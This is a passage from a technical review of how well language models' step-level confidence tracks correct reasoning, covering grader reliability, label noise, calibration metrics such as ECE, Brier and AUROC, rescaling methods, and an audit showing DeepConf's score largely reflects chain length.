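The two tests rank the three sources in opposite orders. Training on labels about future success teaches a model to predict future success, which helps it choose an answer. However, the differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. It had some advantage because people also wrote the test labels, to a similar standard. But on the Olympiad problems, the model trained on continuations scored less than half as much as the one trained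 on human labels, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to similar labeling standards.

### Programs and critics

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as verifying the arithmetic, checking a formal proof or replaying a program's actions. A calculator would catch "25% of 8 is 4" and "8 − 4 = 6" every time. But it would pass "25% of 12 is 3, so 3 pounds come off", where the arithmetic is right but the model has taken a quarter of the number of pens instead of a quarter of the price.

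A critic can judge any of the four properties, depending on its instructions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a critic rate a chain from 1 to 5 on each of factuality, coherence, utility and faithfulness. It also gives the critic the reference answer, which may make it harder for the critic to judge the reasoning on its own merits.

Small differences in the instructions can change how a step is labeled. Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as their critic, with people checking its work. They describe a valid segment as "logically valid" given the problem and the earlier segments, and an invalid one as introducing an error that prevents the model from reaching the right answer. Both descriptions lead to the same label for chain D. In chain C, step three is illogical but doesn't prevent the right answer, so it fits neither description.

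### How reliable are the graders?

Zheng and colleagues tested general language models as critics, along with models trained to score steps. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader correctly identified the first error. The second is the share of error-free solutions that the grader accepted.

| Grader | GSM8K, flawed / sound | Omni-MATH, flawed / sound |
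|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (critic) | 89% / 98% | 75% / 92% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 70% / 91% | 45% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (critic) | 63% / 97% | 37% / 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (critic) | 44% / 6% | 32% / 1% |
| 7B scorer trained on human labels | 53% / 95% | 30% / 86% |
| 7B scorer trained on continuations | 32% / 92% | 14% / 73% |

These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and critics built on current models are probably much better. o1-mini, the only one of the six trained to reason at length before answering, already did far better than the other five. But every grader did worse on harder problems, and the problems researchers train models on have also become harder. The graders also failed in different ways: Qwen2.5-72B accepted most sound solutions but often missed the error in flawed ones or identified the wrong step, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged errors in nearly every solution.

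A grader that judges one property well may judge another poorly. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores on REVEAL, a test set of common-sense reasoning, and found only a weak correlation between how well a grader judged groundedness and how well it judged validity. A small model trained to tell whether one sentence supports another did well on groundedness but scored more than ten points below the critics on validity. On another test set, the ability to spot contradictions correlated strongly with the ability to spot missing premises.

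Step-scoring models can also drift towards judging the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that existing scorers very often gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step, where the answer appears. Such a scorer may be responding mainly to the answer, even though it scores every step.

These weaknesses carry over into research on confidence. Ma and colleagues tested whether measures such as entropy and perplexity can identify wrong steps. They labeled the steps with the 7-billion-parameter scorer that Zhang and colleagues released, calling a step correct if its score passed a threshold. A measure that did well in their test therefore agreed with the scorer, which may have mislabeled some steps.

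Most of the evidence is about mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists a few tests in other fields, including MR-Ben, which covers seven subjects from medicine to computer code. But Lee and Hockenmaier see a shortage of test material for realistic work in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where a step often depends on a document as well as on logic.

### What label errors do to confidence

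*SCAN* (2025) treats the errors in continuation labels as noise in the training data. The simplest kind of noise is a random flip. Let $p$ be the true probability that a step is correct, given everything the model can take into account, and let $e$ be the fraction of labels that are flipped at random. A step receives the label "correct" if it is correct and its label survives, or if it is wrong and its label flips. The probability of that label is

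$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

A model that is perfectly calibrated to the labels outputs $q$ instead of $p$, which moves its confidence towards 0.5. With $e = 0.1$, it gives 0.9 to a step that is certainly correct, 0.1 to a step that is certainly wrong, and 0.74 to a step with a true probability of 0.8 of being correct.

This does limited damage. As long as $e$ is below 0.5, a higher $p$ still gives a higher $q$, so the ranking of the steps survives. Anyone who knows $e$ can also recover the true probability:

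$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Real graders make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a grader passes 30% of wrong steps and rejects 2% of right ones, then $q = 0.30 + 0.68\,p$, and a model calibrated to its labels gives a certainly wrong step a confidence of 0.30. The steps are still ranked in the same order, but a cut-off of 0.5 now accepts steps with only about a 29% chance of being right. Lightman and colleagues found that their scoring model slightly favoured positive labels, so when they used it to label steps for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative.

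The formulas assume that every wrong step is equally likely to be marked correct, and that every correct step is equally likely to be marked wrong. Systematic errors violate this assumption, but random label flips satisfy it. If the grader flips 10% of the labels at random, a model that can tell correct steps from wrong ones learns to report 0.9 for the correct steps and 0.1 for the wrong ones, and the formulas correct these values to 1 and 0.

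Now suppose the grader is again wrong about 100 steps, but all 100 are false steps of one kind, which it always marks as correct. They might come from problems whose answers the model has memorised, so that its continuations reach the right answer even after a false step. The model learns to report 1 for 900 steps and 0 for the other 100, which gives half of the wrong steps full confidence. No rescaling can separate these from the correct steps, because both groups have the same score. More labels from the same grader would repeat the mistake, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated on a test that used those labels.

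Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each err on 10% of steps, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8% of steps, compared with 10% if they all err on the same ones. Zhang and colleagues used two different sources of labels, a critic and continuations, and kept a solution only if both placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the critic's labels. Chain C could still get through this filter. Continuations from its false third step can reach 6 pounds, so they may not reveal the error, and a critic that gives too much weight to a correct final price would miss it too.

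## What calibration means for a step and for a whole chain

Even when all the step labels are right, a model can rank wrong steps above correct ones, or rank them properly but give them the wrong confidence scores. Researchers measure these failures separately, and a model may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c$ for the confidence of a step and $Y$ for its label, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that occurs,

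$$P(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains calibration for image and document classifiers with an example in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. By the same definition, one in five reasoning steps given a confidence of 0.8 should be wrong, so a single wrong step at that level is not evidence of bad calibration.

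Discrimination is the ability to rank correct steps above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct step has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

If 95% of steps are correct and a model gives every step a confidence of 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is only 0.5, the same as guessing, because it gives correct and wrong steps the same score. A model that gives every correct step 0.52 and every wrong step 0.51 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated, since the steps at 0.52 are always correct and those at 0.51 never are.

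A program that picks the best of five candidate steps only needs confidence scores that rank the steps correctly, but one that stops a chain when the risk of an error passes 10% also needs the scores to be accurate probabilities. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards the model during training for giving higher confidence to partial chains that are more likely to reach a correct answer, but doesn't require the confidence to match how often they do.

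### Two error measures on ten steps

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts steps into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the share of correct steps, $\text{acc}_m$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}_m$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of steps $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

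The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each step's confidence and its label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Take ten invented steps, six of them correct.

| Confidence | Steps | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

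The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. The squared errors add up to 1.93, so the Brier score is 1.93/10 = 0.193. There are 24 ways to pair a correct step with a wrong one. The correct step has the higher confidence in 14 of them and ties in 8. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75.

Other confidence scores for the same ten steps show how the measures disagree. The ECE column uses ten bins of equal width.

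| Confidence given to the ten steps | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.193 |
| The same groups, moved to 0.8, 0.5 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 for every step | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.52 if correct, 0.51 if wrong | 1 | 0.08 | 0.242 |

By ECE, the useless constant is as good as the corrected scores and better than the original ones. Its Brier score is much worse than that of either set, because the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate correct steps from wrong ones. Only 0.013 of the original scores' Brier score of 0.193 comes from bad calibration. The other 0.18 arises because the groups at 0.9 and 0.6 contain both correct and wrong steps, and changing the confidence assigned to each group cannot fix that.

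For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, do not use ECE to choose between methods. Their comparison of judges on the 16,548 human-labelled steps of ProcessBench illustrates the problem. An ordinary language model had an ECE of 0.015 after calibration, while their company's own judging model had an ECE of 0.073 without any calibration. But the company's model separated correct from incorrect steps better, and it had a lower Brier score, 0.051 compared with 0.058.

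Published results on answers show the same difference between ranking and calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested two open models on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The models ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82, but their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.200. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the two metrics rank two confidence measures in opposite orders. For one model's answers to questions that need several documents, the probability of the answer's tokens had a better AUROC than a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state (0.72 against 0.55), but a much worse ECE (0.36 against 0.10).

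### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. Suppose a step is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. So the model does best by reporting $p$.

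Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and label, its expected value is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. At $p = 0.7$ this equals $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so a model trained on it would learn to report complete confidence in steps that are wrong 30% of the time.

The logarithmic score, $-\log q$ for a correct step and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. Its penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. (That limit matters when a reward combines correctness with a Brier term, as Damani and colleagues' does.)

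### Bins and rare errors

The last row of the table has an ECE of only 0.08 because 0.52 and 0.51 fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.516 and 60% of steps are correct. If the two values were in separate bins, the ECE would be 0.49. Wide bins let underconfidence in some steps cancel overconfidence in others.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. With few steps per bin, the expected ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a bin holds a single step with a confidence of 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 when the step is correct and 0.9 when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated model gets 90% of such steps right, so its expected gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

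Equal-width bins work poorly for step confidence because most steps may fall into the top bin. Xie and colleagues instead use ten bins that each hold the same number of items. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins and acknowledged that this choice may have affected a result on one of their datasets. ECE figures from papers that bin differently are not strictly comparable.

When errors are rare, ECE can be low even if a model is overconfident. If 2% of steps are wrong and a model is certain that every step is correct, its ECE is only 2%, though it has missed every error. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in two datasets with error rates of about 2% and 3%. The ECE was below 1% in both, but relative to the error rate it was about as large as in other datasets.

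When 98% of steps are correct, the Brier score barely distinguishes a model that gives every step 0.999 from one that gives every step 0.98. The first scores 0.01996 and the second 0.0196. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, at 0.139 and 0.098. It is sensible to compare any score with that of a constant confidence equal to the share of correct steps.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. A detector that flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones has an AUROC of 0.925. Among 1,000 steps with 20 errors, it flags 18 wrong steps and 49 correct ones, so nearly three out of four alarms are false.

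### Turning entropy into a probability

We can assess the calibration of token entropy only after converting it into a probability of being correct. An entropy of 0.8 nats, for example, does not by itself correspond to any particular rate of correct steps. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that several uncertainty measures can take any value from zero upwards, so ECE cannot be applied to them directly.

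Rescaling entropy to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. In the pens problem, the entropy before the crucial digit is 0.80 nats. The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 11.5 nats, so dividing by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.93, but only 70% of chains sampled from that point would write the correct digit.

The conversion has to be learned from data. Researchers take labelled steps that they did not use to train the model and fit a function from the score to the share of correct steps. Three kinds of function are common.

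Platt scaling passes a score $s$ through a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, chosen to minimise the logarithmic score on the held-out steps:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(A s + B)$$

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an entropy that measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They describe such scores as good at ranking, but say they can't be read as probabilities until this step is applied.

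Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T$, and starts from a score $c$ that is already between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Guo and colleagues divide all of a classifier's raw outputs by $T$, which leaves its top choice unchanged. They found that this simple method usually worked best, and on one image dataset it cut a network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But for a single yes-or-no confidence, the formula cannot move a value across 0.5, so no temperature can fix a model that gives 0.9 to steps that are correct only 30% of the time.

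That limit may partly explain an uneven result that Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*. They asked models to state their confidence in each piece of evidence behind an answer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.297 to 0.125 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 0.508 to 0.326 for the smaller Phi-4.

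Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected value never falls as confidence rises, and fits the staircase-shaped function that minimises the squared error. Fitted to the ten steps above, it would produce the corrected values 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The 0 is based on one step, so the ECE in the table would probably not stay perfect on new steps. Platt scaling makes stronger assumptions and can work with fewer labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor needed only 100 labelled solutions to reduce the ordinary judge's step ECE from 0.211 to 0.015.

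The judge's AUROC was 0.940 both before and after calibration. A function that always rises with the score doesn't change how steps are ranked, so calibrating with one cannot fix a score that ranks them badly. For example, suppose Platt scaling on token entropy gives $A = -4$ and $B = 3$. The confident wrong digit from the earlier example, with an entropy of 0.13 nats, then gets a confidence of 0.92, while the harmless choice among four connectives, with an entropy of 1.39 nats, gets 0.07.

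A fitted function also depends on the mix of steps used to fit it. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately collected wrong solutions. If half of the PRM800K steps with a given score are correct, about 87% of steps with that score would be correct in a collection where 95% of all steps are correct, provided that the scores of correct steps and of wrong steps are each distributed as before. Agnihotri and Kapoor had this problem with final answers. They fitted Platt scaling on problems of mixed difficulty, and on problems that the model being trained mostly failed, the average confidence was 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right.

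Huang and colleagues avoid the conversion. Their rank-calibration requires only that higher uncertainty goes with lower average correctness, and it compares ranks to measure departures from this. The method suits entropy and allows partial credit for correctness. However, a program cannot use it to determine whether the risk at a given step is 2% or 20%.

### From one step to twenty

Suppose a chain has twenty steps and each is correct with probability 0.98. If the steps were independent, the whole chain would be sound with probability

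$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

So one chain in three would contain an error, although every step looks safe. But the steps are not independent. They share the same question, which may be easy or hard for the model, and each step builds on the text before it, so a single misreading can make every later step wrong.

This effect can be large. If 2% of twenty-step chains are wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, each step is correct 98% of the time and 98% of chains are sound. If steps are still correct 98% of the time but no chain has more than one error, 40% of chains contain an error and only 60% are sound. A constant confidence of 0.98 in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

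A product that is always exact uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all sound}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(Y_j = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{j-1} = 1)$$

Each factor is the chance that step $j$ is correct given that all the earlier ones are. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by such a product. Their labels stop at the first error, so their model learned to judge each step only when all the earlier ones were correct, as the formula requires. Choosing solutions by their lowest step score instead of the product gave nearly as many right answers (77.6%, against 78.2%). The product slightly favours shorter solutions, since every extra factor below 1 lowers it.

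Once a chain has gone wrong, a step's score depends on what the judge takes for granted. In chain D of the pens problem, "8 − 4 = 4" follows from the false discount of 4 pounds. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, call such a step a propagated error. Their method, ARES, judges each claim using only earlier claims that are themselves sound. Where soundness is uncertain, it averages over the possible sets of premises $\alpha$:

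$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} P(\alpha)\,\mathcal{E}(\alpha, C_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(\alpha, C_k)$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the premises in $\alpha$ support claim $C_k$. Suppose steps one and two are certain and step three has a 0.1 chance of being sound. Step four gets 0.95 if the premises include step three and 0.05 if they don't, so its overall score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

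The number of premise sets doubles with each added claim, so ARES samples them at random. On long synthetic chains, it found errors with an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points better than the best alternative. On PRMBench, a test set for step-scoring models, it did no better than a language model that simply read the whole chain.

The probability that steps three and four are both sound is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, where 0.95 is the chance that step four is sound if step three is. Using 0.14 instead of 0.95 would give 0.014, which counts the doubt about step three twice because the 0.14 already includes it. Anyone who multiplies step scores needs to know whether each score assumes that the earlier steps are sound.

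### Right answers from wrong chains

A flawed chain can still reach the right answer, so the probability that a chain is sound can differ from the probability that its answer is right. Suppose that, of the independent chains above, the 67% that are sound all reach the right answer, as do 30% of the flawed ones. The share of right answers is then 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.77. A model that used the product of its step confidences as its confidence in the answer would be underconfident, even if every step probability were exactly right.

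Some studies that report calibration "at each step" measure confidence against the correctness of the final answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that the ECE of token probabilities rises from 0.186 at the start of a chain to 0.312 seven steps later. It used final answers because it had no step labels, and it notes that these figures concern the prediction of eventual success rather than the correctness of steps. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compares step scores with the share of sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. Math-Shepherd's soft labels use the same target, which can be well above 0 for a false step.

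Calibrated answers therefore do not imply calibrated steps. If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right, its answers are calibrated, but 20 of those 80 may rest on a false step to which the model gave 0.99. Calibrated steps do not imply calibrated answers either. If a model gives every step 0.98 and 98% of the steps are correct, the share of chains with no false steps could still be 60% or 98%. The share of right answers also depends on how often flawed chains still reach the right answer.

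Ishii and colleagues give an example in which a single confidence score for the whole output would hide an error in the evidence. Asked whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first, the model correctly answers "Kurosawa" with a confidence of 0.8. Its evidence dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of the reference date of 1951, and the model gives that claim a confidence of only 0.3.

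## Do token probabilities already track correct steps?

Chen and colleagues doubt that token probabilities reliably rank correct steps above wrong ones, and calibration cannot fix a bad ranking. If they are right, training has to create a signal of correctness rather than build on an existing one. Several studies have therefore compared token confidence with correctness in models that had not been trained to make the two agree.

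Their results look contradictory because they concern different claims. One claim is that wrong steps have lower confidence on average. Another is that confidence can identify an individual wrong step. A third is that confidence helps predict whether a step is correct, even after accounting for the length of the chain and the difficulty of the problem.

### Wrong steps have higher entropy on average

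The clearest positive result comes from Zhu and colleagues' study of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They averaged token entropy over each segment and compared the segments their critic labelled valid with those it labelled invalid. Valid segments clustered at low entropy, while invalid ones had a higher mean and a long tail of very uncertain segments, a significant difference (p < 0.001). When they aligned the chains at the points where the reasoning turned from valid to invalid, average entropy was sharply higher there than in the neighbouring segments.

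A small difference can produce a p-value this low. A common measure of size is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Suppose d is 0.12 and both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. With 1,500 segments in each group, the p-value would be about 0.001, but the AUROC would be only 0.53. In their analysis of segments, Zhu and colleagues report averages and distributions but no AUROC.

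Differences in problem difficulty can also produce a gap in average entropy between wrong and correct steps. Suppose a model writes 100 steps on easy problems, all with an entropy of 0.2, and two are wrong. It writes another 100 on hard problems, all with an entropy of 0.6, and 30 are wrong. Over all 200 steps, the average entropy is 0.58 for wrong steps and 0.37 for correct ones, and the AUROC is 0.76, well above chance. But entropy can't distinguish wrong steps from correct ones within either group, because every step in a group has the same value.

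Difficulty doesn't explain the spike well, because the segments being compared come from the same chain. But the spike may mark a point where the reasoning could go more than one way, rather than an error. In the pens problem, entropy was the same whether the model went on to write "2" or "4". To show that the spike marks errors, researchers would have to compare it with the entropy at the same point in chains that made no error there.

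### Can entropy identify a single wrong step?

Wei and colleagues tried to classify individual steps. They ran solutions from ProcessBench through five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. For each step $t$ they computed how far the average token entropy $H_t$ had fallen since the step before:

$$\Delta H_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

The values of this number for correct steps and for first errors overlapped almost completely. Cohen's d was between −0.02 and 0.12, and the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is about what guessing would give. If an error brought a jump in entropy, the number should have been low or negative at the first wrong step.

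The five models included the one Zhu and colleagues studied, so the choice of model cannot fully explain why the two results differ. A likelier reason is that other models had written the ProcessBench solutions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they measured a model's uncertainty while it processed another model's reasoning, which may differ from its uncertainty while writing its own. They also report classification results only for the change in entropy, and the level of entropy might do better. Even without these explanations, the two findings are compatible, because entropy can spike on average across many errors though few individual errors stand out from its ordinary fluctuations.

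In Wei and colleagues' data too, correct chains ended with lower average entropy than incorrect ones, in all five models and on all four sets of problems. The fall in entropy was weaker in two Qwen3 base models on two of the sets. These averages cover different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, show a case where even average token entropy does not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. On AIME 2024, it fell at similar rates in both for two models. They offer this as an illustration, not a systematic test, and one of the two was a Qwen3 base model, the type in which Wei and colleagues found the weaker pattern. Their explanation is that token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can disappear while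 the model is still heading for a wrong answer.

A model can also assign high probability to the next token because it is repeating itself. Kim and colleagues show a solution in which Qwen3-8B-Base repeatedly writes the same identity, states that it lacks one of the quantities, and proposes another approach, and is still doing so at "Step 245". By then, every token should be easy to predict from the previous repetition. Such breakdowns are common in weaker models. GPT-5, used as a judge, found repetition, invented facts, a drift to another problem or a similar failure in 58% of the incorrect answers from five Qwen models.

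### What does an nDCG of 0.90 mean?

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable figure in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*. They sampled 8,000 solutions to MATH500 problems from another 1.5-billion-parameter model. They scored each step by the average log-probability of its tokens and also with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that Zhang and colleagues released. The two rankings agreed with an nDCG of 0.9022, and Wang and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities are a reliable signal of step quality.

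Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, comes from research on search engines, where it rewards a ranking for putting the most relevant results near the top. Here the "results" are steps, sorted from the highest log-probability to the lowest, and the relevance $\text{rel}_i$ of the step in place $i$ is the reward model's score. In its usual form, the measure adds up the scores of the first $k$ places, with less weight on lower places, and divides by the sum for the best possible order:

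$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{best possible DCG@}k}$$

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, but an nDCG of zero does not mean "no relation", as a correlation coefficient of zero would. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and the reward model scores eight of them 1 and the other two 0.

| Order of the steps | nDCG over all ten places | nDCG over the top five |
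|---|---|---|
| Both bad steps last (the best order) | 1 | 1 |
| Random order, on average | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Both bad steps first (the worst order) | 0.74 | 0.45 |

A random order would score higher than 0.9022 over all ten places, but lower over the top five. A random order's score also rises with the share of good steps, and if the reward model gave every step the same score, any order would get a perfect 1. The model in this study solved about 86% of MATH problems, so most of its steps were probably good. In describing the test, Wang and colleagues state neither the value of $k$ nor the score of a random order, so 0.9022 could mean strong agreement or none.

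The reference ranking also comes from a reward model that makes mistakes. Even real agreement between the two models could arise because both favour the same kind of text. A routine line of algebra has predictable tokens and is usually correct, so it would probably get high scores from both. A fluent step with a false premise is a harder case, because if the reward model misses the error, the language model's high confidence would appear justified.

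The same paper has some indirect evidence that the ranking is better than random. Wang and colleagues' training method uses step confidence to choose which steps to leave out of the updates. The trained model answered 54.5% of questions correctly across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4% when the method chose steps at random. The gap is small and may vary between training runs. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the omitted steps were wrong.

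### An audit of DeepConf

Confidence has had more success in choosing between whole chains. DeepConf is a well-known method for this. Its offline version scores each chain by the chain's least confident window of 2,048 tokens and drops low-scoring chains before a majority vote. But shorter chains are more often correct, and measuring length requires no extra computation. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, an audit from October 2026, examines whether the score provides any information beyond length.

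The audit uses 8,000 chains from the same small model that Zhu and colleagues studied, 16 for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. It computes the AUROC for each problem and averages these scores, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot affect the result. It excludes chains that hit the 8,192-token limit before answering, which leaves 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems with both right and wrong answers.

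| Score used to rank the chains | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH500, ranking chains by length beat ranking them by DeepConf's score by 0.130, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K, they did about equally well. To remove the effect of length, the audit fits a straight line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the length, comparing only chains for the same problem. It then ranks the chains by how far their scores lie above or below the line. This ranking was no better than chance on either benchmark. The average confidence of the whole chain behaved the same way.

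Part of the reason is that the minimum of a set of values tends to fall as the set grows. The lowest of three die rolls is 2.0 on average, and the lowest of ten is 1.2. Likewise, a longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window confidence tends to be lower even if the model is no less confident overall.

The lowest window's confidence can still depend on length after averaging over 2,048 tokens, because token confidence drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens and a long average preserves these drifts. If the ups and downs were independent from token to token, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about 45 ($\sqrt{2048}$), and the lowest window would hardly depend on length.

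The audit tests this explanation inside individual chains, so differences between problems or answers cannot affect the result. As the examined part of a chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in its lowest window fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Randomly shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which destroys the slow drift, reduced the fall to only 0.15. In another artificial copy, which kept the same mixture of slow and fast swings but scrambled their timing, the fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, more than in the real chains. The drift alone can therefore produce the fall, without any error in the reasoning.

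### Is length a confound or a symptom?

One argument against controlling for length is that errors may themselves make chains longer. Zhu and colleagues found that incorrect chains contain many more segments than correct ones, and that most of the extra text comes after the error. If an error makes a chain both longer and less confident, controlling for length also removes some of the real connection between confidence and error.

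I would expect this to explain some of the drop in AUROC, but it does not rescue the score.

Even among the MATH500 chains that reached the right answer, the lowest window's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for average confidence. Most of the dependence on length therefore comes from taking a minimum. Whatever the cause, a score that cannot improve on length is of little use for choosing between finished chains.

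A chain's final length is unknown while the model is writing it, so confidence might still be useful for monitoring chains in progress. The audit simulates this by stopping chains when confidence drops. On MATH500, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy with half the full compute, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at moderate levels of compute.

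The audit could have missed a modest signal, because its interval for the length-removed AUROC on MATH500 runs from 0.37 to 0.61. Fu and colleagues reported DeepConf's gains for much larger models on harder problems, where length and correctness may be related differently. Choosing better chains also could not raise accuracy much on MATH500, because the majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%. GSM8K left more room for improvement (91.0% and 98.0%), but no confidence score gave a consistent gain there either.

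One measure still carried a little information after the effect of length was removed. Confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next in incorrect chains, and a score based on these fluctuations had a length-removed AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks. Combining this score with length did not improve on length alone.

None of this evidence tests individual steps, because the labels only mark whether final answers are correct and the windows are too long to isolate a step. A step score could succeed where DeepConf's fails. But a score based on a step's least likely token has the same weakness as DeepConf's minimum, so researchers should check whether it depends on step length.

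### Low confidence at "Wait"

In the audit, token confidence on MATH500 fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains, though incorrect chains had slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8).

A dip of this kind is weak evidence of an error. Kim and colleagues sampled 320 responses in which one of four reasoning models expressed doubt although no contradiction or failed check had appeared. GPT-5 judged that the reasoning had already gone wrong in 24% of cases on average, with a range of 16% to 37% across models. Even when the doubt is justified, the low confidence appears at the word "Wait", after the faulty step.

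### Where in the chain, and after what training?

The relation between confidence and correctness also depends on how a model was trained. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of problems. The first learned to imitate correct reasoning chains from a stronger model. The second learned by reinforcement learning on final answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own chains and the stronger model supplied target probabilities for each token.

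They measured DeepConf's token confidence at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and tested how well it predicted whether a majority vote would solve the problem. After the reasoning, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the 10% of chains with the highest average confidence. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Version of the model | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
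|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
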